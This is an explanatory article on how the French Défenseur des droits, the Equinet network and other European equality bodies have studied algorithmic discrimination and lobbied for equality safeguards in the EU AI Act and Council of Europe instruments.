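# The Défenseur des droits, Equinet and European equality bodies' work on AI and discrimination

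## The institutions and the French role among them

Equality bodies are public institutions that promote equal treatment and help people who have suffered discrimination. EU law requires every member state to have at least one. France's is the Défenseur des droits, an independent rights ombudsman; the title refers to both the institution and its head. Most European equality bodies belong to a network called Equinet. Since 2019 they have worked through it on discrimination by AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, selects benefit claimants for inspection or recognises faces. They have tried to establish how such systems discriminate and what existing law can do about it, and have lobbied for equality safeguards in new European rules on AI. They are now learning to use the powers those rules give them.

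### What an equality body does

Most of the work starts with a complaint from someone who suspects that an employer, a landlord or a public office has treated them unfairly. Staff check whether equality law covers the case, ask the other side for an explanation and often look for a settlement. Equality bodies also give legal advice, publish studies and send recommendations to governments and companies. Their role in court varies by country. Some can bring cases themselves, while the Défenseur des droits submits observations, which are legal opinions on disputes between other parties. The Défenseur cannot award damages or order a company to change its software. Two EU laws of 2024, the Standards Directives, set minimum levels of independence, resources and powers for all these bodies.

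The Défenseur des droits grew partly out of France's duty to carry out the EU equality directives, in particular the race equality directive of 2000, according to an interview with Claire Hédon, who became its head in 2020 (Hédon, Giraud and Tietze). It took over the functions of an earlier anti-discrimination authority, the HALDE, which operated from 2005 to 2011. It also handles disputes between people and public services, defends children's rights, oversees the conduct of police and other security forces, and protects whistleblowers. Hédon's predecessor, Jacques Toubon, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that he had signed 304 formal decisions in 2019 and that 80% of the institution's attempts at amicable settlement succeeded.

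This combination of duties is useful for complaints about algorithms. A family that loses a benefit after an automated check may have two grievances, one about the office's refusal to explain its decision and another about a system that targets single mothers or foreigners. In many countries these complaints would go to different institutions, but in France both can go to the Défenseur des droits. The institution published a report on AI systems in public services in 2024, according to its annual report (Défenseur des droits, 2025).

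### Direct and indirect discrimination

Equality law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and neither requires an intent to harm. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex, age, disability or ethnic origin. For example, a landlord discriminates directly if he stops answering an applicant after hearing their African surname. Indirect discrimination arises from a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A shop that hires only cashiers taller than 1.75 metres discriminates indirectly, because the rule excludes far more women than men and the job doesn't require that height.

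Software can produce both. In October 2026, Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* reported that former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of using AI to build recruitment software that screened out women, older people and people of African origin. The company denies it. If the accusation is true, this is direct discrimination, and the automation changes little in the legal analysis.

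Indirect discrimination is harder to see than direct discrimination. The Défenseur des droits examined a possible case in Parcoursup, the national platform that most French school-leavers use to apply for the first year of higher education. Some universities rank applicants with their own algorithms, and one of the criteria was the school an applicant came from. In a decision of January 2019, the institution found that this criterion could put young people of foreign origin at a disadvantage around Paris, where housing and schooling are strongly segregated, even though it did not mention origin. Proving an actual disadvantage would require comparing admission results across groups, which a rejected applicant cannot do from a single letter.

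### The European setting

Two organisations with similar names make the European rules. The European Union has 27 member states and passes laws that bind them, and often companies and individuals too. The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, is a separate human rights organisation of 46 states, including every EU member. It drafts treaties, which bind the states that ratify them, and recommendations, which bind nobody but which courts and governments may use as a guide. The European Court of Human Rights belongs to it. (The Council that negotiates EU laws with the European Parliament is a different thing again: it consists of ministers from the EU's member states.)

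Equinet, based in Brussels, is part of neither the EU nor the Council of Europe, but it represents its members before both. Equinet's *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*, an overview of its work on the subject, puts its membership at 48. ENNHRI is the equivalent network for national human rights institutions, whose remit covers human rights in general. Belgium's equality body, Unia, is active in both networks. France is represented by the Défenseur des droits in Equinet and by the CNCDH in ENNHRI. The CNCDH is a consultative commission that advises the government and reports each year on racism. The Défenseur des droits (2022) contributes to that report as an outside institution, and in its contribution to the 2020 edition it stressed that its missions and powers give it different means of action. Both French institutions, through their respective networks, backed the joint statement on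 AI that Equinet and ENNHRI issued in 2023.

ECRI, the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, is part of the Council of Europe, not the European Commission. It has monitored racism in the member states since 1994. Each state appoints one member, who is supposed to act independently of that state. ECRI commissioned the 2018 study by the Dutch law professor Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that is the starting point for much of the later work. It also holds a yearly seminar with equality bodies.

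The EU's main law on the subject is the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. It regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. It prohibits a few practices, including certain forms of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters. Uses that can seriously affect someone's life, such as recruitment, credit scoring or decisions on welfare benefits, generally count as high-risk. They remain legal, but the makers of such systems must manage the risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Lighter duties apply to systems such as chatbots, which must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses carry hardly any obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose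 models, the large systems on which many products run.

### What the Défenseur des droits had done at home

The Défenseur des droits published a guide on recruiting with digital tools in 2015 and a report on the fight against benefit fraud, including its data-based checks, in 2017. Its fullest early statement on algorithms was a declaration issued in May 2020 with the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The English edition, *Algorithms* (2020), called the subject a long-standing blind spot in public debate.

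Its argument starts with the criteria an algorithm uses. Some protected characteristics can be lawful criteria in particular settings if their use is proportionate, such as health in insurance or age in bank lending, but in the institution's view sex and origin never can. Discrimination seldom requires a designer to enter a forbidden criterion. A system trained on past hiring data, which will show few women in senior posts, may rate women as less suited to them. A combination of harmless-looking details can also stand in for a protected characteristic. The declaration gives the example of the American retailer Target, which built a model to identify pregnant customers from their purchases of 25 products.

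Predictive policing adds a further difficulty because the system's results become part of its later data. If police have made most of their arrests in certain districts, the software sends more patrols there, the patrols record more offences, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. The Défenseur des droits therefore wanted systems to be checked regularly after they go into use, as medicines are monitored for side effects.

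The declaration ends in four recommendations:

- Train the people who design algorithms in equality law, and train those who buy and use them to keep a critical eye on the results.
- Pay for European research on measuring and preventing bias, since most of the existing studies concerned systems in the United States.
- Extend the duties of transparency to private as well as public algorithms, and give outsiders access to the criteria so that they can look for bias.
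- Require an assessment of discriminatory effects before a system goes into use, as Canada had begun to do for its federal institutions in April 2020.

The demand for outside access matters most for an equality body, because algorithmic discrimination often shows only in statistics about whole groups. The people harmed may never suspect it, and explaining one decision to one applicant cannot reveal the pattern. The Défenseur des droits also warned about cases where an official formally takes the decision but in practice approves whatever the software proposes.

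The declaration, however, lists how to prove discrimination as an open question, along with whether Europe should regulate algorithms according to risk. The AI Act has since answered the second question.

In July 2021, three months after the Commission proposed the Act, the institution published a report on biometric technologies, which recognise or assess people by features such as the face, the voice or the way they walk. The declaration had already noted that some facial recognition systems made far more errors with women and with people who are not white, because the pictures used to train them showed mostly white men. The 2021 report also covered privacy and the freedom to move about and demonstrate without being watched, concerns that would remain even if a system recognised everyone equally well. Biometrics was later one of the disputed points on which Equinet lobbied during the AI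 Act negotiations.

### The French part in Equinet

The 2020 declaration already drew partly on European work. According to the Défenseur des droits, its work with other Equinet members and a seminar held with the CNIL in May 2020 had shown how little legal and technical expertise was available. Equinet's *Algorithmes* in turn made the French text available to the other members on the network's AI platform.

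Equinet set up a permanent group of AI specialists from its member institutions in 2022. Equinet's overview, in which the latest dated event is from March 2024, lists Valérie Fontaine of the Défenseur des droits as the group's moderator and Milla Vidina, of Equinet's own staff, as the network's coordinator on AI. The moderator's post puts a French official at the centre of exchanges between the national experts, but it does not make Equinet's positions French, and the network's public texts do not record which member proposed what.

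The clearest French contribution to the network's training is a study visit the institution hosted in Paris on 13 April 2023, followed by a meeting of the AI group the next morning. The visit covered how equality bodies can use data protection law, and partnerships with the authorities that enforce it, against discrimination by AI. According to Equinet's *Artificial intelligence study visit*, Fontaine presented the cooperation with the CNIL on algorithmic bias, and the CNIL ran its own session. Participants also heard from PEReN, a government data science centre that gives regulators technical help, and from La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights campaign group. A lawyer from the Défenseur des droits presented a pending case of indirect discrimination.

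Equality bodies have good reason to use data protection law, because to pursue a discrimination complaint they must first know whether an algorithm played a part and roughly how it works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges organisations that make significant automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also requires a written impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, can inspect systems and impose fines. Information obtained in these ways can support a discrimination claim.

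The 2020 declaration describes a Dutch case in which several associations challenged SyRI, a government system that estimated how likely people were to commit benefit or tax fraud. The government conceded that it had used the system in districts with many benefit recipients, although it had no evidence of more fraud there. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI because the system was so opaque that it violated the right to private life. The associations won without having to prove discrimination, so the people affected got no ruling on whether the state had treated them unequally. A more transparent system with the same targets might have survived the challenge.

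### The French part at the Council of Europe

The Défenseur des droits has one well-documented role of its own at the Council of Europe, as a partner in training. The Council of Europe first ran a course on AI and discrimination for British regulators, then adapted it for France in 2021. The first French edition was meant for staff of the Défenseur des droits and the CNIL. According to the Council of Europe's *AI Completed activities*, 87 people registered and 56 earned a certificate. The second edition, in 2022, was also open to ministries and civil society and drew about 70 participants. The Council of Europe lists further French editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Belgium, the next most frequent host, has had three.

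The 2026 edition of the course ran online from January to April with about 200 participants, including staff from the broadcasting and banking regulators. The Council of Europe's announcement, *AI and discrimination*, also noted that France had designated the Défenseur des droits as an authority for protecting fundamental rights under the AI Act. The last of the four modules covered how to apply the new AI rules, so the course now trains some of the officials the Défenseur des droits will have to work with.

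The Défenseur des droits is less visible in ECRI's seminars. The October 2025 seminar in Strasbourg included a panel on algorithmic bias and racial profiling. The programme in the Council of Europe's *Faire progresser l'égalité dans une ère de recul de la démocratie* (2026) lists speakers from Equinet, the Finnish and Dutch equality bodies and the European Network Against Racism, an association of campaign groups, but none from the Défenseur des droits, though its staff may have attended without speaking. ECRI's French member, Anne-Françoise Tissier, chaired a different panel, but she sits on ECRI as an independent expert, not as a representative of the Défenseur des droits.

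The public attendance lists of the committee that drafted the Council of Europe's 2026 recommendation on equality and AI are firmer evidence of the French role. The committee met four times between February 2024 and October 2025. The Council of Europe's *Report of the 1st meeting* and *Report of the 2nd meeting* list no member for France. The *Report of the 3rd meeting* lists an official of the French government's social affairs administration, who sent her apologies. She also sent apologies for the last meeting, at which the committee agreed the draft, according to the *Report of the 4th meeting* (2025).

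Nobody from the Défenseur des droits was a member or an independent expert at any of the four meetings. A lawyer from Belgium's Unia was one of the independent experts, so staff of national equality bodies could serve in that role. Equinet had observer status and attended three of the meetings. It also contributed to consultations on the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, and from January 2023 it was an observer on the committee that negotiated the text. The only documented participation by a French equality body in work on the treaty or the recommendation was through membership of Equinet.

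## Establishing how AI discriminates and what existing law covers

Much of this European work goes back to one legal study. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, tried to answer four questions:

- In which fields does AI have discriminatory effects, or could it soon have them?
- Which legal safeguards exist, and which are governments considering?
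- What should organisations that use AI, equality bodies and monitoring bodies such as ECRI do about the risks?
- Which kinds of action, from legislation to self-regulation, can reduce them?

He based the report on published research, without examining any system himself, and called it a "quick scan". He wrote it for the Council of Europe's Anti-discrimination department. In a later article, *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, he describes it as a report for ECRI. The opinions in it are his own and not official Council of Europe policy.

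### Six routes to discrimination

Most current AI relies on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in a large set of examples and uses them to predict something about new cases. Its makers decide what to predict, which examples to use and which facts about each person to record. Any of these decisions can disadvantage a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius, mostly following a 2016 article by the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, describes six ways AI can lead to discrimination, of which only the last requires bad intentions.

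1. The makers choose a target variable (what the system should predict, such as who will be a good employee) and class labels (the categories into which it sorts people). Some definitions of "good" favour one group over another.
2. People label the training examples, and their prejudices go into the labels. In the 1980s a British medical school built an admissions program from its own past decisions. The staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced the bias.
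3. The makers collect data that leave some people out. Boston used a smartphone app that recorded bumps in the road as volunteers drove. If fewer poor people have smartphones, the city hears less about potholes in poor districts.
4. The makers select features, the facts recorded about each person. An employer who looks for graduates of famous universities will miss groups that rarely study there.
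5. A feature serves as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. In 2009 researchers showed that they could predict whether a man was gay from his Facebook friends.
6. An organisation picks such a proxy on purpose, because this is harder to detect than open discrimination.

Proxies are difficult to remove. A postcode may help predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, but it may also indicate the borrower's origin. Deleting it can make the predictions less accurate, and Barocas and Selbst concluded that the only sure way to avoid systematic disadvantage was to accept lower accuracy overall.

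In *La protection juridique contre la discrimination algorithmique en Europe*, published in December 2025, Xenidis gives largely the same causes as the earlier list. She adds poor testing, before and after a system goes into use, and the speed and number of automated systems, which can spread one fault through a whole administration.

### A recruitment example in numbers

Zuiderveen Borgesius illustrates a badly chosen label with a hypothetical employer that counts staff as good if they are rarely late. Suppose people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work. Traffic jams and unreliable trains will make them late more often, even if they do the job better in other respects. Software trained on these labels can learn to associate a long commute with being a bad employee, and rank applicants who live far away lower.

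In this example, which uses invented numbers, the employer shortlists 120 of the 200 applicants who live near the centre (60%) and 30 of the 100 who live far out (30%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.5, so applicants who live far out are half as likely to be shortlisted.

That is not yet the comparison that a claim of discrimination on grounds of origin requires. Such a claim compares people with and without an immigrant background, and some of each live in both areas. Suppose that 80 of the distant applicants and 40 of the central ones have an immigrant background, and that the software treats everyone in the same area alike:

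| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living near the centre | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Living far out | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| With an immigrant background | 120 | 48 | 40% |
| Without an immigrant background | 180 | 102 | 57% |

The ratio between the last two rates is about 0.71. *Regulating for an Equal AI* (Allen and Masters, 2020), a report commissioned by Equinet, explains that whether this is low enough to be evidence of discrimination depends on the legal system. American guidelines on recruitment use a four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of a harmful effect. The EU's Court of Justice has set no such threshold. It accepts a smaller gap as evidence if the gap has lasted a long time, and EU law also allows claimants to rely on evidence other than statistics. If the immigrant applicants were spread evenly, 60 in each area, the ratio would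 be 0.84, so the employer would pass the American test but could still face a case in Europe.

Once a claimant has shown a particular disadvantage, the employer can still justify the practice if it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Wanting punctual staff is probably a legitimate aim. Whether the ranking is appropriate depends on how well it predicts lateness, which the employer would have to demonstrate. Necessity is the hardest part to show, because there are milder ways to get people to work on time, such as asking for references or moving the start of the shift. A bus company whose drivers start at five in the morning has a better case than an office with flexible hours. The employer could also drop distance from the calculation. Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions an American recruitment firm that does this because distance correlates too closely with race.

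### What existing law catches and what it misses

Since indirect discrimination depends on effects, the five unintended routes can all lead to an unlawful result. Equality bodies have already applied the existing rules to software. In a Finnish case that Allen and Masters report, the country's non-discrimination tribunal found, without needing a law on AI, that a lender's scoring process had led to discrimination. The lender had refused credit because of the applicant's place of residence, gender, age and language.

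The main obstacle to proving discrimination by AI is obtaining evidence, as the Parcoursup case showed. The legal standard is also vague, because whether a practice is justified depends on all the circumstances of the case.

Coverage also varies with the protected characteristic. EU law forbids discrimination based on race or sex both at work and in the sale of goods and services, but for age, disability, religion and sexual orientation it mostly covers only employment. An older person whom an algorithm turns down for a loan must rely on national law, which does provide this protection in many countries. Allen and Masters describe a case in which an equality ombudsman investigated how a state-owned bank had calculated the credit risk of a customer over 60, and the bank changed its rules.

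Data protection law helps with the evidence, as the cooperation between the Défenseur des droits and the CNIL has shown. Article 22 of the GDPR also in principle forbids decisions made entirely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises, but where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, people can still ask for a human to reconsider. Article 22 does not apply if a human genuinely weighs the computer's recommendation before deciding, as when a bank employee does so before refusing a loan.

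Zuiderveen Borgesius points out two further limits. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, so a statement that 80% of a postcode's residents pay their bills late falls outside it until someone applies it to a particular resident. The law's strict rules on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, are meant to protect people from discrimination, but an organisation that doesn't hold such data will find it hard to check whether its system discriminates.

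Some unfair treatment escapes both fields of law. Suppose an online shop finds that users of a certain web browser are willing to pay more, and raises its prices for them. If browser choice does not correlate with sex, origin or another protected characteristic, equality law does not cover the price difference. Machine learning can create any number of such groups, and some of them hurt people who are already badly off. Several American online shops charged less in big cities, where customers had other shops nearby, so poorer people in the countryside paid more. Most equality laws do not prohibit discrimination based on financial situation.

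This gap is narrower under some laws. French law also prohibits discrimination based on place of residence and economic vulnerability, which would bring the distant job applicants closer to a claim of direct discrimination. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of characteristics that ends with "other status", but the Convention doesn't directly regulate private companies, so it would be of little use against the online shop.

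### Rules for each sector or one law for AI

Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that Europe probably needed new rules, but argued against a general law on AI because the risks and the values at stake vary with how it is used. A chess computer has little in common with a system that predicts crime. Even among systems that judge people, a wrong prediction may lead to an arrest in one case and to a slightly higher price in another. Criminal courts must respect the presumption of innocence, while contracts between businesses and consumers start from the freedom to choose one's terms. Insurance depends on pooling risks, which hardly matters elsewhere.

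He proposed that lawmakers examine each sector in three steps. They would first establish which rules apply and their purpose, then find out how organisations use AI and what can go wrong, and finally ask whether AI undermines the rules' purpose. They would change the law only where it left an important risk uncovered.

This is a good way to decide what counts as unfair, but it is less convincing for problems that occur in every sector. A rejected job applicant, a rejected borrower and a benefit claimant all need to know that software was involved and how it treated other people. Zuiderveen Borgesius himself suggested that the law could require the whole public sector to use only systems that experts had assessed for risks and could audit. Allen and Masters also warned against regulators working in isolation, since the same system may concern the authorities for equality, data protection,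 finance and product safety.

The AI Act falls between the two positions. It is a general law, which Zuiderveen Borgesius advised against, but its duties depend on how an AI system is used. It does not make browser choice a protected characteristic.

### Advice to equality bodies and ECRI

Zuiderveen Borgesius gave equality bodies and ECRI much the same advice. They should learn the basics of AI and bring in computer scientists, for single projects or permanently. The computer scientists need not specialise in AI, because comparing a system's inputs with its outputs often reveals a problem. Equality bodies and ECRI should also keep in touch with academics and with digital rights and consumer groups, and they could commission research and press for better laws.

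Some of the advice depends on equality bodies' national powers. They could require, or at least suggest, that public authorities consult them before introducing AI that makes decisions about people. They should try to take part early when authorities buy such systems, so that contracts allow outsiders to inspect the systems. Where they can go to court, they could pick cases that would clarify the law. He also recommended cooperating with data protection authorities, and the Défenseur des droits worked jointly with the CNIL in 2020. Public information campaigns could also help, but he warned against making individuals responsible for defending themselves.

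### What equality bodies knew in 2019

In the summer of 2019, Equinet commissioned two British barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, to produce a study that its members could put into practice. Allen and Masters organised their work around six questions: what equality bodies should do about AI, what capacity they have for it, how they can gain more, whom they should work with, whether the debate on AI ethics supports legal rights to equality, and how well other forms of regulation work alongside those rights.

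The work began with an online survey of Equinet's members, open from July to September 2019. Thirty organisations replied, and the network had 49 members at the time. More than 70% of respondents said they were considering the effects of AI on equality, and more than 60% were planning action or had started it. But 70% were not defining good practice, and only about half were considering working with other national organisations. Most had heard that AI was in use in their country but did not know where, and they rarely received complaints from the public about it.

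These percentages probably make the network look better than it is, because institutions interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Some institutions also sent several responses, so the figures may count them more than once.

The Défenseur des droits and its Belgian and Dutch counterparts were the only three institutions that added information to their survey answers. The Défenseur reported that it had begun a formal project on algorithmic discrimination and was considering working with the CNIL and outside technical experts. Besides its decision on Parcoursup, Allen and Masters list a decision on scoring by banks and insurers and an October 2018 opinion on algorithms in the justice system. This work put it among the more active members. Still, Allen and Masters had the impression that equality bodies generally acted on whatever cases happened to reach them, and called for a more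 strategic approach.

Their map of AI uses in Europe, based on information from members and research by AlgorithmWatch, lists France under seven headings, including facial recognition, recruitment, credit and insurance, and fraud detection. They also single out the French rule that public authorities must tell people when an algorithm contributed to a decision about them. The rule gives people a reason to ask questions, though it does not prevent discrimination.

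### A gym door and a face scanner

Allen and Masters apply equality law to four case studies. Case study A is about a British gym chain whose computer used members' titles to decide which changing room they could enter. A female medical doctor could not open the women's changing room with her card because the computer treated "Doctor" as a male title. This was direct sex discrimination, which cannot be justified under EU law in such a situation. The gym admitted the mistake and made amends without going to court. The case was easy partly because the woman could tell she had been locked out, whereas a job applicant excluded by a similar rule might never have noticed.

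Case study B deals with facial recognition, which puts some groups at a disadvantage by making more errors about them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two researchers in the United States, tested commercial programs that classify faces by sex. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In December 2019, an American government institute also found large disparities in a different task, matching a face to a stored photograph. The rate of false positives, in which a system mistakes one person for another, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It was highest for East Asian and for West and East African people, although several algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces.

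Allen and Masters argue that systems in Europe were unlikely to be better and could easily discriminate indirectly. A police force would probably have a legitimate aim, such as identifying suspects quickly, but they doubt that it could justify using such a system to pursue that aim. In trials by the London police, 63.64% of the verified matches were wrong, and a system that is mostly wrong hardly achieves its aim. This figure is relevant only to justification, because it does not by itself show that any ethnic group fared worse. They add that developers can reduce bias with better training data, so a user who could have had a less discriminatory system will struggle to show that the worse one was necessary.

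They predicted that judges would consult the EU's ethics guidelines for AI when deciding whether an aim was legitimate and the means proportionate. They also relied on *Danfoss*, a 1989 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an opaque pay system can justify an inference of discrimination. If courts extended this to AI, a company would have to explain its software, and secrecy would count against it. The Dutch court in the SyRI case came fairly close to this reasoning when it counted the lack of transparency, combined with the risk of hidden bias, against the government, although it was not applying equality law.

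The report ends with 30 recommendations in three groups:

- Equality bodies (17 recommendations) should set up teams on AI, consider hiring data scientists, hold inquiries into how AI is used, look for gaps in national law and consider test cases.
- National authorities (6) should map the use of AI and publish the results, for example through a register of public systems, and give equality bodies adequate powers and money.
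- Equinet, the EU and the Council of Europe (7) should train and consult equality bodies, coordinate research across countries and keep trade agreements from blocking access to algorithms.

Equinet (2022) later drew on the report for its demands on the AI Act.

### How often AI discriminates

Neither the 2018 study nor Equinet's report establishes how often AI discriminates. Most of the cases that Zuiderveen Borgesius collected came to light because academics or journalists looked for them, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how widely organisations used AI for decisions, let alone how often it discriminated. The Equinet survey measured what equality bodies knew and did.

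Allen and Masters come closest to measuring discrimination with an audit of software that selected British benefit applicants for extra checks. The software rated 33% of applicants as high-risk, while the authority had expected 20%. Ten high-risk applicants picked at random were all working women. That is a good reason to investigate, but Allen and Masters acknowledge that the result could be a coincidence because the sample is so small.

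A later Council of Europe study, *Étude sur l'impact des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023), cites a survey by the software company DataRobot in which more than 36% of businesses reported difficulties or commercial harm from biased algorithms. This figure doesn't measure how many people suffered discrimination, but individual cases can be very serious. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a biased risk-profiling system contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of people and left victims in deeper poverty.

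### The gaps that remain

Allen and Masters agreed with Zuiderveen Borgesius that existing law forbids much of the discrimination that AI causes, if someone can prove it. Bartoletti and Xenidis did not dispute this, but they wanted states to affirm that Article 14 of the Convention covers discrimination by proxy, which suggests that the law was less settled than it had seemed. They asked for the same clarity on intersectional discrimination, which affects people through a combination of characteristics. In the tests of face classification, for example, comparing all women with all men would partly hide the high error rate for darker-skinned women.

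They also asked states to consider changing the rules on evidence to share the burden of proof more fairly. People who complain of discrimination should have a right to know whether an algorithm was involved, and organisations might have to publish statistics on their systems' results. With such statistics, claimants would depend less on courts extending *Danfoss*. Bartoletti and Xenidis also proposed a separate Council of Europe recommendation on AI and equality, and a committee began drafting one in 2024.

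Xenidis wrote her 2025 report after the EU had adopted its AI Act and the Council of Europe had adopted its treaty on AI. She still lists gaps, including a lack of transparency, access to justice and cooperation between institutions. She wrote it with the equality bodies of Belgium, Finland and Portugal, in a project that also produced the Council of Europe's policy guidelines on the new rules. The Défenseur des droits was not a partner in the project.

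Xenidis includes simple automated systems that follow fixed rules because some of them fall outside the legal definition of AI. The gym's computer may well be one of these. The woman could still rely on equality law, which applies whatever technology the gym uses, but safeguards written only for AI might not protect her.

Restrictions on collecting and processing data are also still on the list, seven years after Zuiderveen Borgesius described the problem. An employer that holds no information on its applicants' origin cannot fill in the last two rows of the recruitment table, so it cannot give those figures to an equality body that asks for them.

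## Arguing for equality safeguards while the laws were written

The European Commission modelled its AI Act proposal of April 2021 on the EU's product safety laws. Makers would check their high-risk systems before selling them, and market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe toys from sale, would enforce the rules. The draft would have let equality bodies see a system's documentation and request a technical test, but it would have given people who suffered discrimination no way to complain.

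Equinet published its general demands in 2022, before the Council and the Parliament settled their positions. The Council did so in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, according to the database European Sources Online. Equinet followed with detailed amendments in July 2023, early in the trilogue, the closed negotiation over the final text. In November, it issued a joint statement with ENNHRI, shortly before negotiators reached a deal on 9 December.

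### The opinion of 2022

The Défenseur des droits published Equinet's general demands in French in *Pour une IA européenne protectrice et garante du principe de non-discrimination* (2022), an opinion with eight recommendations. In two of them, on the law's purpose, Equinet wanted the Act to name non-discrimination as a leading concern and to define harm by people's rights instead of by product safety. Equinet argued that product safety rules do not reflect the immaterial and collective harm that discrimination can cause. A defective machine injures a particular person, and a doctor can document the injury. When recruitment software marks down one group, however, each applicant loses only a chance of a job, while the group as a whole may lose access to a profession.

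Equinet overstated its case when it wrote that the Commission's proposal classified systems as high-risk exclusively on the basis of product safety law. The proposal also listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and welfare decisions, and Equinet defended that list in 2023.

Three recommendations would have created new duties for those who make or use AI. They would have had to assess a system's effects on equality before it went into use and at intervals afterwards, with outsiders taking part so that developers did not judge their own work alone. They would also have had "equality duties", which go further than the ban on discrimination. By this Equinet meant duties to prevent discrimination, promote equality among staff and customers and, for public authorities, consider equality in laws, budgets and policies. A bank with such duties would have to monitor how its credit software treats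 different groups, even if nobody had complained.

Equinet also wanted the Act to vary its rules by risk only after an impact assessment had established the risk. This would have been hard to carry out, because even the maker of a spam filter might have needed an assessment to show that the filter was harmless, whereas the Commission's approach lets a company check a published list to see whether strict duties apply. Elsewhere in the opinion, Equinet limited compulsory assessments to systems with evident risks of discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with this demand. It also claimed that the GDPR requires an impact assessment for every machine learning system, but the provision it cited covers only extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects.

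The other three recommendations deal with redress and enforcement. People harmed by an AI system of any risk class should be able to seek a remedy, alone or as a group, and get an explanation they can understand. A complaint from an equality body should trigger an investigation. Market surveillance authorities should have to consult equality bodies whenever a case concerns discrimination, and governments should fund lasting cooperation between them. Equinet reasoned that a regulator without a mandate for fundamental rights is poorly equipped to protect them, and that without a clear division of labour the authorities would duplicate each other's work.

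This programme came from Equinet rather than the Défenseur des droits. The opinion follows Equinet's *Regulating for European AI that Protects and Advances Equality* almost point by point, and the French text is described as an Equinet opinion. Milla Vidina wrote the English paper with information and comments from the network's AI specialists. According to its disclaimer, the views are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of individual members. The Défenseur des droits is one of the 47 organisations the paper lists. By publishing a French version, the institution showed more support than membership alone implies. Its staff may have helped with the English text, but the credits name no national contributors.

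The French translation departs slightly from the English text. The English introduction describes the Commission's proposal as forthcoming, although later pages criticise its Article 7. The French introduction corrects this. The English text also calls for an explanation of a decision, while the French calls for an explanation of the logic behind it.

### The amendments of July 2023

For the trilogue, Equinet set out its amendments in three columns, showing the Council's text, the Parliament's and its own. This layout suited negotiators, who had to merge the Council's and Parliament's drafts. Equinet's announcement directed readers to a French version on the website of the Défenseur des droits.

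Many of Equinet's proposed changes were only a few words long. Where the Parliament wanted national supervisors to "coordinate" with other authorities, Equinet wrote "cooperate" and added a reference to non-discrimination. It also proposed that equality bodies help train the supervisors' staff. The Parliament had introduced a right for individuals and groups to complain to a supervisor. Equinet proposed extending this right to associations and equality bodies, and requiring supervisors to inform equality bodies of complaints about discrimination.

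Both drafts already gave equality bodies access to the documentation of high-risk systems, but Equinet pointed out that its volume and technical complexity could prevent them from assessing a system. It therefore also proposed amendments requiring documents "in accessible language and format" and giving equality bodies the right to request a technical test if the documents were too unclear to use.

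*Ensuring European AI that Protects and Promotes Equality for All*, a summary of Equinet's demands, also listed provisions that the network wanted negotiators to keep, including the Parliament's rules on telling people that an AI system had affected them. These rules matter because claimants under EU equality law must show facts that suggest discrimination before the other side has to prove that there was none. A job applicant who doesn't know that software ranked the applications will rarely be able to show such facts.

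Equality bodies also asked for powers and money for themselves. Equinet backed a Parliament amendment, which it read as letting them require companies to correct, withdraw or recall a system. It also wanted the Act to refer to the proposed Standards Directives, which linked equality bodies' resources to algorithmic discrimination. Its main argument, a reasonable one, was that without cooperation a supervisor and an equality body could reach contradictory findings on the same system.

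Governments nevertheless had reason to be cautious. Equinet's 2019 survey had shown gaps in equality bodies' knowledge of AI. *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, by the legal scholars Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), points out that these bodies' powers also vary immensely. Equinet wrote that more than 30 equality bodies in the EU already decided cases and issued sanctions, but this hardly describes the Défenseur des droits, whose powers are more limited.

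### The joint statement of November 2023

By November, Equinet considered that the negotiations had "partially fallen short" on equality. It joined ENNHRI in a statement on behalf of more than 60 public authorities in over 40 European states. The figure describes the combined membership of the two networks, not institutions that signed one by one. Equinet and ENNHRI made seven demands:

1. Treat every system on the list of sensitive uses as high-risk, with no exemption for its maker to claim.
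2. Make national supervisors and the AI Office, the new EU-level supervisor of general-purpose models, cooperate with equality and human rights bodies and give them access to documents.
3. Let individuals, associations and equality bodies complain to both, even without an identified victim.
4. Require independent testing of all general-purpose models, not only the most powerful ones, by people who include experts on rights.
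5. Require private as well as public users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's rights, with input from equality bodies.
6. Remove the exceptions to the bans on sorting people by biometric data, reading their emotions and watching them live in public places.
7. Prohibit predictive policing in a provision of its own, for administrative as well as criminal offences.

### Demands and adopted text

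The table compares the main demands from 2022 and 2023 with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act as adopted.

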